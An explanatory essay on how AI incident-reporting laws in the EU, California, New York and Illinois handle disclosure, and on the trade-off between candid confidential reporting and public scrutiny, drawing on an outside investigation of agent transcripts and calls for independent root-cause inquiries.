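Incident reports required by law mostly go to regulators. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed these duties as of May 2026. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reports of serious incidents involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk go to national authorities. Under Article 55, reports of serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk go to the EU AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, so even a complete EU total would not be comparable with a count from the AI Incident Database.

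Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, but it does not specify a method, so two companies could comply and still calculate rates on different bases.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and are limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. California's law exempts individual reports from public-records requests, but the text signed in September 2025 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report from 2027 with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. A reader could compare its totals from year to year but could not recount them. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as having no public disclosure requirement, which for California is right only about the individual reports.

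SB 53 has a useful rule for other documents, such as the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe and explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An auditor or court could later check whether the reason was good.

Illinois instead uses annual audits, starting in 2028. An audit gives an outsider access to closed records, but the public can check more if it gets the auditor's findings than if it is told only that the audit took place.

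### Candour against public checking

The two main arguments for confidential reporting are that companies may investigate less or describe incidents more vaguely if they expect every report to make headlines, and that technical details can help attackers. The Hugging Face investigation gives the first argument some support. OpenAI let the team see over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which it would be unlikely to publish, and supplied more when the team pointed out gaps.

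Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgement calls during editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. Most of the redactions they mark protect intellectual property rather than prevent misuse.

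A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's terms and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. If companies won't grant it, the commenter wants legislators to consider requiring it for severe incidents. METR also wants deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, and could take weeks or months. If investigators had a legal right to access, they wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the company, but they would still need its staff to be willing to explain the data.

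Some information from confidential reports can still be published. NASA's aviation reporting system removes identifying details and then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. AI regulators could publish the number of reports they received, the number they accepted as serious, the definition they used and their reasons for rejecting the rest. Anonymity is harder to protect when the law covers so few companies, because "one security breach in March" may be enough to identify the developer. Annual totals reduce that risk, but outsiders cannot use them to check any single incident.
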